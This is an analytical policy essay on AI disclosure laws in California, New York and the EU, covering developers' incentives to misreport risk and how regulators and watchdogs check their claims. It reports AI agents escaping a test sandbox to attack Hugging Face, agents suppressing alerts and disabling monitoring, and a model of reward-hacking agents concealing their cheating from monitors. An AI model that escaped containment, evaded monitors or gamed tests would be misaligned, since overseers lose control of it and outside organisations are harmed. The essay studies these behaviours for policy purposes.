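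The new laws require the developers they cover to disclose something, but SB 53 does not make companies prove that their safety measures work, as Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects. Readers of a Californian model report must therefore still decide how to interpret a missing test or an empty phrase.

An article on the economic policy website VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. A regulator could do so by publishing a table showing, for each kind of dangerous ability, which developers reported a test result and which did not. The machine-readable summaries that Illinois will require should make such a table easy to produce.

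### What a developer gains and risks

When readers are too trusting, whether a developer misreports depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a developer knows its system belongs in the higher of two risk classes. Declaring the lower class saves it an amount *C*, the cost of the safeguards, paperwork and delays that the higher class would bring.

Suppose first that the developer files its declaration confidentially. A regulator discovers the truth with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*. The developer's average loss is *pF*, so misreporting pays when

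*C* > *pF*.

Now suppose the declaration is public. Customers and investors who believe it are worth a further gain, *M*, to the developer. But outsiders may expose the misreport, with probability *q*, and exposure costs the developer *R* in lost sales, staff and goodwill. The regulator's chance of finding out becomes *p′*, which is at least as high as *p* because outsiders can pass on what they learn. A public misreport pays when

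*C* + *M* > *p′F* + *qR*.

Both kinds of misreport save *C*, so publication makes misreporting less attractive only if

(*p′* − *p*)*F* + *qR* > *M*.

*M* is easy to overlook. A false declaration filed with a regulator deceives a few officials, and putting it on a website also gives the company free advertising. Publication therefore makes the lie more valuable to the company if nobody outside can check it.

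Suppose that falsely declaring the lower class saves a developer $20 million, and that public belief in the declaration brings it another $5 million. The fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, and exposure by outsiders costs the developer $100 million. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out if the declaration is confidential and a 20 per cent chance if it is public.

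| Chance that outsiders expose the misreport | Average gain from a confidential misreport | Average gain from a public misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $19.9 million | $22.8 million |
| 5 per cent | $19.9 million | $19.8 million |
| 10 per cent | $19.9 million | $14.8 million |
| 25 per cent | $19.9 million | −$0.2 million |
| 40 per cent | $19.9 million | −$15.2 million |

The fine alone cannot deter this developer. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $20 million. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. European fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover, which is $300 million for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. A fine of that size would deter the confidential misreport if the regulator caught about one in fifteen.

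Publication increases a developer's gain from misreporting if outsiders expose fewer than about one misreport in twenty. Between one in twenty and one in four, publication reduces that gain, but the developer still does better by lying. Above roughly one in four, the developer does better by reporting honestly. A law could therefore lead to some real exposures, and look successful, while most developers in this position still had good reason to misreport.

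Nearly all the deterrence in the example comes from *R*, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this kind of pressure as a game between AI creators and users. Safe products cost creators more to make, the media monitor creators' safety practices and report their findings to users, and users decide whether to adopt a product. Bad publicity hurts a creator only if it drives users away. An employer that bought the grading program to save recruiters' time may keep using it after reading that the register entry was false, although job applicants, who are not the customers, would be angrier.

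*R* also varies between companies. A developer that expects to publish dozens of declarations loses more if it is caught, because readers who catch one false declaration will doubt all the others. A small firm with a single product and no public reputation may lose almost nothing beyond the fine.

Outsiders may also wrongly accuse honest developers. Honest developers then risk losing *R* too, so only the difference between the two rates of accusation deters misreporting. If critics in the example damaged one honest developer in ten just as badly, they would have to expose about 35 per cent of dishonest ones, instead of 25 per cent, before honesty became the better choice.

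### Misreporting without telling a lie

The developer in the example told an outright lie, which a single leaked email could expose. It has safer ways to mislead readers, most of which also make it harder for a regulator to show that it made a false statement.

Vague wording is the simplest way to misreport. If a developer writes "we found no significant uplift" without saying how much uplift would be significant, a critic who obtains the test results can dispute the word but can't show that the sentence is false.

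A developer can also publish only its best results. In a version of the sales game that Milgrom studied, the buyer has time to take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, each with a score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes the best five. Those five will average about 86, while all 20 will average about 50. Milgrom's buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many pieces of data there are and assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. A reader of a model report usually doesn't know whether the developer ran five tests or 20. A requirement to list every test, even without results, would help readers discount the published scores properly.

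Which tests a developer runs matters as much as which results it reports. Testers who spend an afternoon asking a model blunt questions will find fewer risks than testers who spend a month trying to elicit dangerous behavior. A developer can run only the shorter test, describe it accurately, and classify the model as low-risk.

A developer can go further and not assess itself at all. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that pressure to disclose could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, for fear of having to publish what they find. They draw this point from METR, which evaluates AI models.

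Mandatory publication can discourage testing. Suppose customers would pay $100 million for a model they knew to be safe and $40 million for one they knew to be dangerous. If they think an untested model is equally likely to be either, they would pay $70 million for it. A developer that tests and must publish every result gets either $100 million or $40 million, which also averages $70 million, minus the cost of the test. If it could hide a bad result and sell the model as untested, testing would be profitable. A duty to publish results therefore works only if developers must also test or customers distrust untested models. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

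Developers who write their own scales can also change them. A model that would have reached the third level under last year's framework may reach only the second under this year's, with no change in what it can do. A careful reader can detect this from the justification that SB 53 requires, but may have to compare several versions of the framework. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety, lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective in July 2026, and version 2.1 of Meta's framework, dated October 2026, which also has a new name. Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks often, since models change quickly and California requires a yearly review, but frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a lower classification reflects a safer model or a more lenient scale.

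Redaction is the most visible of these methods because the developer has to declare it. Readers then know that something is missing, whereas a report can leave out a test entirely without their knowing. But honest developers also have permitted reasons to redact, such as protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity, so readers cannot easily tell a hidden bad result from a real secret.

### Why binding promises tend to be vague

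A developer writing its framework might promise that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release, or it might write that it "involves external experts where appropriate". Before SB 53, the specific promise carried little legal risk and made the company look serious. Now, if a rival launches early and managers release the model after ten days of testing, they have broken the law. The vague wording would have allowed that release, so the company's lawyers will prefer it.

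Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum for these commitments. A company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing an updated policy. A developer that foresees a problem with a precise promise can therefore withdraw it, but has to do so publicly.

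It is also unsettled how precise a promise must be before a court will enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework "remains legally unclear". That uncertainty gives cautious lawyers another reason to avoid dates, numbers and words like "every".

The fine is too small to deter much lying, so it probably doesn't explain much vagueness on its own either. But a lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal documents. Journalists can also test precise promises more easily than vague ones, so a developer that makes clear commitments is easier to embarrass than one with an empty framework.

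Other pressures encourage developers to be more specific. Large customers may ask for specifics before they sign a contract, and a developer with strong safeguards has reason to describe them in terms that a weaker rival could not copy. New York's requirement for detail may have the same effect. Anyone could measure the net effect of these opposing pressures by counting the checkable promises in each developer's framework before and after January 2026.

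### Why would a developer overstate the risk?

A developer is often unsure which class its system belongs in. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system belongs in the higher class, and that wrongly declaring the lower class would cost it $40 million on average, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Declaring the lower class then has an expected cost of $8 million. If the lower class is worth $25 million in savings and extra sales, the developer will choose it. But a developer that already has most of the required safeguards might gain only $3 million, so it would declare the higher class even though it thinks the system probably belongs in the lower one.

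This kind of *over-classification* can be a reasonable precaution, and a developer can say openly that it could not rule out the danger. The declaration misleads readers only if it presents the precaution as a finding that the danger exists.

A less innocent motive is advertising. A developer that declares its model close to expert level in biology or hacking also tells investors and customers that the model is very capable. For such a developer, *M* is negative, because declaring the lower class would lose it sales. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in November 2025 that several companies had announced that year that their models posed increased risks of enabling biological threats. Those announcements could reflect honest reporting, caution or salesmanship, and readers would need the test results to tell which.

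Few people have a reason to catch a developer that overstates its system's risk. A regulator worried about disasters will not make it a priority, and a campaign group may welcome the admission. The wording of SB 53's false-statement rule covers overstatement, but a developer could easily argue that it acted in good faith. If developers routinely put harmless systems in the higher risk class, readers will gradually lose the ability to tell from the classification which systems are dangerous.

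### Do penalties produce honesty or better hiding?

Charnock and colleagues think developers "face only weak incentives to mislead". They accept that reports about the models a company uses internally are hard to verify, and that a developer could understate the risks if nobody can check. But they argue that California requires developers to publish a framework, and that such documents create a written record. If a developer's claims later turn out to be incomplete or misleading, regulators and others can confront it with that record.

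A lasting record makes misreporting riskier. A leak, a lawsuit or a better test could expose a false declaration three years after publication, so a developer should count the chance of exposure over the declaration's whole life, not just in the first month. But the record deters misreporting only if someone eventually discovers the truth. In the invented example, a developer that expects a one-in-ten chance of exposure by outsiders over the life of the declaration still gains $14.8 million by misreporting. Charnock and colleagues are right about developers that have valuable reputations and expect to be found out, but they give no evidence on how many such developers there are. Their argument is weakest for the summaries of internal use that California keeps confidential, because outsiders will never read them.

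Heavier penalties seem the natural remedy, but they can also encourage concealment. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, makes this argument about AI agents in training, not about the companies that build them. An agent in Hochberg's mathematical model can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task is impossible. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *d*<sub>K</sub>, and concealment costs the agent an extra *c*. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches a cheat, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

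*d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> > *c*.

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 30 per cent of concealed cheating. The agent then does better to conceal its cheating than to cheat openly if the effort of concealment is less than 0.6 times the reward. Adding a fine equal to the reward doubles the effort the agent will accept, to 1.2 times the reward. A large enough fine can still make concealed cheating worse than giving up, provided the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest work. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine had to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

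Companies do not go through this kind of training, so the result applies to them only by analogy, but their managers can make the same comparison of costs and benefits. The developer in the earlier example, with a 40 per cent chance of exposure, would lose $15.2 million on average by misreporting. If it could cut that chance to 10 per cent, perhaps by using vaguer language and sharing test results with fewer employees, it would instead gain $14.8 million on average, less the cost of hiding. If hiding cost $5 million, the developer would hide and misreport. Raising the reputational loss from $100 million to $250 million would deter it again, because even a 10 per cent chance of exposure would then cost it $25 million on average.

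Concealment takes effort for Hochberg's agent, but it may save a developer money. A company that skips a difficult test doesn't have to pay for it, and also avoids creating a document that could later prove it knew about the danger. This may be the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes the argument more worrying for companies than for agents.

The evidence that penalties backfire is limited even for AI agents. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs in which coding models could pass a visible test while failing hidden ones. Large gaps between visible and hidden test results were less common with heavier penalties, appearing in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty for apparent deception and 13 of 90 runs with the heaviest penalty. Hochberg states that these data do not show that penalties increased concealment.

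Hochberg's two alternatives to a plain penalty have rough equivalents in disclosure law. The first is to remove the reward for cheating. A legislature could do this by requiring the same basic safeguards in both risk classes, so that developers would save little by declaring the lower one. That would reduce *C*, but it would also burden developers whose systems really are low-risk. The second is to reward honest reports and check a sample of them, since a reward without checks encourages false reports.

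*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a legal version of the second idea, called a safe harbour. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or none, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. This gives the company a reason to look for its own mistakes, but the strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. Forgiving California's $1 million fine would hardly affect the developer in the example, and a safe harbour can't stop customers from leaving once they read the admission.

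Safe harbours offer providers more in Europe, where fines are larger. But the EU is already lenient towards providers that correct a wrong classification on time, so they have little reason to come forward. A provider that reported its error before anyone asked would usually be treated the same as one that said nothing until officials investigated, and it would start paying for the high-risk requirements sooner.

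## Can regulators find out whether a declaration is true?

Regulators can demand documents that a developer would never publish, and some can also question staff, enter offices and test a model. California, for example, used such powers in 2026, and its attorney general said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its test agents more than 80 times, about three times as many incidents as it had made public. But the state started asking only after one of those incidents had become world news. There is much less evidence that regulators check declarations nobody has complained about.

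### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has separate powers over AI systems and general-purpose models. Its powers over AI systems apply when the system's provider also built the underlying model. If the company selling the program that grades job applications had also trained the underlying model, and had registered the program as not high-risk, the AI Office would investigate instead of the Austrian authority.

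Under the amended Articles 75 to 75c, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Office could begin with a "simple request" for information. The company doesn't have to answer, but the Office can fine it if its answer is misleading. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer. The Office can also order the company to keep documents, give access to the program and explain how it works, and it can appoint outside experts to help. During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff for explanations. They might find usage logs, which rejected applicants cannot see, showing how often recruiters opened the "weak" folder.

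A company that refuses to cooperate with a formal decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

Misleading the Office may be cheaper than refusing. The same company could pay up to €300 million for breaking the act's requirements, but only up to €100 million for giving a misleading answer to a request. Suppose a truthful answer would reveal a breach and lead to the full €300 million fine. A misleading answer would lead to both fines, €400 million in total, if the Office detected it, and to no fine if it didn't. Misleading the Office would therefore cost the company less on average unless the chance of being caught was more than 75 per cent. The Office might fine a cooperative company less than the maximum, which would make honesty more attractive.

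The company can also offer commitments, and the Office may make them binding and close the case. The Office can reopen the case if the company misled it into accepting them. The Office must publish these decisions and any decision that a company broke the rules, with the company's name and the penalty. Customers and journalists would learn some of what the inspectors found.

The Office can do little with these powers against hiring software yet, because the high-risk requirements do not apply to such software until December 2027. The articles also give officials no right to enter premises outside the EU, and the best-known American developers do much of their research in California.

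The Office's powers over general-purpose models matter more for claims about catastrophic risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Of these powers, only evaluation could settle whether a model really gives no expert-level help in making a biological weapon, because officials could repeat the developer's tests or run harder ones.

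### What the AI Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, calls the Office's approach before that month "very cooperative". The Office asked providers of the most capable models additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

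In October the EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. They concerned summer incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations. The Office had first looked at documents the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. Another question concerned reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers can help regulators check a declaration, since a risk assessment that ignores 50 known incidents is probably wrong. But regulators still rely on the companies to answer accurately.

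The extent of the Office's powers is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, a developer could have a serious accident with an unreleased model and argue that the Office has no authority over it.

The newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations of models and, if necessary, fines. They point out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Under the 2026 amendment, the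 Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the EU's normal budget procedure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main American case began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them. They attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700 and reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

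On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They drew on press reports and Hugging Face's technical account of more than 17,000 hostile actions. They said that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated, and had not noticed the escape. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

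The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop tests of this kind and to protect whistleblowers. They also listed 11 kinds of material for it to preserve, including records of earlier break-ins and any concerns about safeguards. They could not force the company to answer a letter, but warned that it could face sanctions in a later lawsuit if it failed to keep the evidence.

California went further, announcing a formal investigation in September and on 30 September serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to supply information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

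The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it contained its test models. The company had given assurances that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such tests. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

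The state's complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two totals may not count exactly the same kind of event, and the state has an interest in making the gap look large. Even so, a journalist could not have learned the higher number from OpenAI's publications.

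The state says it still lacks most of the details. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If this is true, the subpoenas alone did not get the state the evidence within seven weeks. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get it, because a judge can order a party to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath.

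OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said in a statement quoted by Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Its complaint about being singled out is a weak defence against the claim that its assurances were misleading. Other laboratories may well have the same trouble containing their agents, but OpenAI's statements about its own controls could still have been false. Its publications after July are better evidence of openness, though they cannot show that its statements before July were accurate.

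### Why the lawsuit relies on older laws

The caption of the complaint cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53, although that law had been in force for more than six months when the attack took place. SB 53 could still play a part, because the state can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The penalties that Xinhua reports come from the Unfair Competition Law.

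The older laws probably suit the case better. SB 53's ban on misleading statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that its assurances about test environments were about something much smaller, like the five datasets at Hugging Face. It could also use SB 53's good-faith exception, which the Unfair Competition Law lacks. SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

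SB 53's duty to report incidents might not have helped much either. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only those that show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have had dozens of escapes that met neither definition, and any reports it filed would have been confidential.

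The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted one per defendant for each of 100,000 customers who had relied on a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $500 million.

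California can sue a developer over claims in either a blog post or a model report, so putting claims in a blog post instead does not avoid legal risk. SB 53 adds most when a developer would otherwise have said nothing, because it requires statements that the state can later compare with the evidence. It is hard to predict whether California will use SB 53's own penalties. After a campaign group accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating (Fortune, 2026).

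### Officials depend on what developers record

SB 53 gives the state no routine way to verify that developers keep their commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so to catch only fairly egregious cases. The Hugging Face case fits this prediction. The victim raised the alarm, and California opened its formal investigation weeks after OpenAI announced the attack.

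Even a regulator with unlimited legal powers can obtain only the evidence that exists. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar evaluators testified to Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. The 15 attorneys general quoted press reports that OpenAI's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

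OpenAI could therefore have reported its figure of more than 80 honestly and still have undercounted. Officials who demand every record of a lost agent will receive only the cases that the company's monitors noticed. A developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, and will look safer to a regulator that only counts incidents. To correct for this, officials would have to examine the monitoring, for example by having engineers try to slip a test agent past it.

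Checking a declaration takes technical staff, and the state offices are only beginning to hire. New York announced the first full-time employee of its new AI oversight office on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He became deputy director, responsible for overseeing the law's introduction. Besides handling developers' filings, the office must write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

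A good compliance lawyer can tell whether a framework covers all ten topics and whether an assessment arrived on time. Judging a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes biologists and people who know how to get the most out of a model. Most people who know how to do that work for developers or for the few organisations that test models for them. New York can charge large developers for the office's costs, so it may be able to afford these experts later. Until then, it will have to rely heavily on the developers' explanations of their own results.

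### What regulators gain and lose by pursuing a case

Officials choose which suspicions to pursue, and developers can guess which ones they will drop. The previous section's calculations left this out by assuming that a regulator has a fixed chance of discovering a false declaration and then fines the developer.

Political pressure draws regulators towards incidents the public has heard of. California's attorney general is an elected politician, and after the Hugging Face attack even states as different from California as Texas and Alabama were demanding action. A developer can therefore expect a determined investigation if its misreport contributes to a famous accident, but it has much less to fear if it puts a model in too low a risk class and no accident follows. Most misclassified models will probably never cause a public incident, so this kind of enforcement does little to deter developers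 from misreporting in the first place.

A developer will care less about the penalties in a state law if it expects the federal government to defeat or replace that law. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order announcing a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House criticised the "patchwork" of state rules when New York presented its new employee.

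A highly public lawsuit may also teach other developers to disclose less. Bonta told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), a figure that OpenAI itself had admitted. A rival with 60 such incidents that officials have not yet asked about can now see that the number could be used against it if disclosed. A safe harbour for early and full reports could reduce this problem. However, the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents to the public suggests that the state objects to the failure to disclose as well as to the incidents themselves.

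Fear of losing in court pushes regulators towards claims that are easy to prove. Developers do challenge disclosure laws. The AI company xAI sued Bonta in December 2025 to block a different California law, which requires developers to reveal information about their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". PPC Land reported that xAI also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. A state that expects such lawsuits will prefer to sue over a missing document or a broken promise. Suing over a risk classification would mean asking a judge to choose between two sets of experts, and SB 53's good-faith exception would help the developer.

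Such caution can reduce a small expected penalty to almost nothing. In the earlier example, the regulator had a 20 per cent chance of discovering a public misreport. If it sues in only half of the cases it discovers and wins half of those, the chance of a fine drops to 5 per cent. California's maximum fine of $1 million would then cost the developer $50,000 on average, compared with a gain of $25 million from the lie.

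A regulator's closeness to industry has mixed effects. Officials need regular contact with developers to understand the technology, and a developer that expects advice instead of a fine is more likely to mention a problem early. But a developer that deliberately misreports can also expect a warning first, which makes misreporting less risky because the developer has time to correct its documents.

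There is little evidence so far that close relations with regulators have protected companies for long. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he sued OpenAI over a different danger. The AI Office likewise moved from cooperation to formal requests within three weeks of getting its powers. New York's office may face more lasting pressure because the companies it supervises will share its costs, though they must pay whether or not they like its decisions.

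### How regulators do on the four checks

| Check | What officials can do | What they have done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published the declaration? | Read its website; demand the figures that show whether the law applies to it | New York scheduled registration of developers for November 2026; California will not say whether it is investigating a complaint | Good |
| Does it agree with the developer's other statements? | Compare public statements with internal documents and confidential answers | California compared over 80 admitted incidents with 27 disclosed ones | Good |
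| Did the developer do what it says? | Demand records and question staff; in the EU, also inspect premises | California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies; the court has yet to decide | Good after an incident, poor before one |
| Is the risk classification right? | In the EU, test the model; in California, demand the developer's own test results | The AI Office has sent questions about risk assessments | Poor for the most capable models |

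Regulators will probably do better on the fourth check for ordinary software such as hiring programs. Once a national authority has identified the right program to examine, it can often use Article 80 to settle the classification without technical tests.

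## What have journalists and campaign groups been able to check?

Journalists, researchers, campaign groups and others without legal powers over a developer are good at finding gaps and contradictions in what it publishes, but they usually cannot see what it has done. Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a small nonprofit called the Midas Project used two public documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. It made a similar accusation in September 2026. Both times, it could show what OpenAI had promised and published, but not what the company had done. Occasionally outsiders can find out more, as when researchers used public traces to uncover an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed.

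### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was the first in which OpenAI treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that level of capability, though it had no definitive evidence of it.

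A High classification brings extra duties under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The dispute was about one entry for High cybersecurity in the framework's table of safeguards for each capability level. The entry requires safeguards "against misalignment" that meet the framework's High standard when a model is in "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model is one that causes harm without a user asking it to, for example by sabotaging its developer's research.

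The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card, where it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

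The clause supports the Midas Project's reading because it does not mention autonomy. The framework does use the words "in conjunction with", but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. There, OpenAI wrote that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass technical safeguards might undermine the company's control of all other risks. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard should apply only where the risk it addresses exists.

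Two other passages in the framework count against that argument. One table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any of the main risk categories. If the cybersecurity clause covered only models with long-range autonomy, it would add almost nothing to that requirement. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI should therefore have presented the model's lack of autonomy as part of its case for the safeguards, not as a reason to skip making the case.

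At least one outsider had read the clause the same way ten months earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted in April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added "probably". That qualifier gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the clause is ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It also used opposite standards of proof for the two abilities. OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model did not have long-range autonomy because it lacked evidence of it.

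The other evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that exercises on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested it on multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project could point out the conflict but had no way to resolve it.

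The Midas Project also could not inspect OpenAI's internal safeguards, but it had less need to because OpenAI had described their main weakness. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The Midas Project's case would have been much weaker without that admission and the note about ambiguous wording, so other developers may conclude that they should disclose less.

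OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in future versions. Fortune, which had reported the accusation, changed its headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed it.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its safety framework under SB 53. OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". It can now argue that breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework does not by itself violate SB 53, although a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either document would still be unlawful.

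Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's findings, that Anthropic had similarly separated its promises shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its detailed policy as a voluntary document and wrote a less detailed one to comply with the law.

OpenAI's new framework sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model). It also covers harmful manipulation, but without tiers. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra since May without publishing a tier for any of them. The group only had to look for the tiers in the three system cards to make this claim.

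Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The wording of the new framework gives each side something to rely on:

| Topic of the passage | What OpenAI wrote | Whom it helps |
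|---|---|---|
| Estimating risk | It uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI |
| Accepting risk | It reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Midas Project |
| Loss of control | Its tiers remain "exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself | OpenAI |
| Reporting | It records the results in a model report and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere | Both, since a tier is a result but the passage does not name tiers |

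The text therefore supports this charge less clearly than the one in February. Forlini wrote that the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each model a tier in all four categories, but the document does not go that far. However, if OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, it would be an obvious result to include in the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires. If it had not, it would have to explain why doing so was not "appropriate and practicable". Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned a tier, though the AI Office may know from the full model reports it receives.

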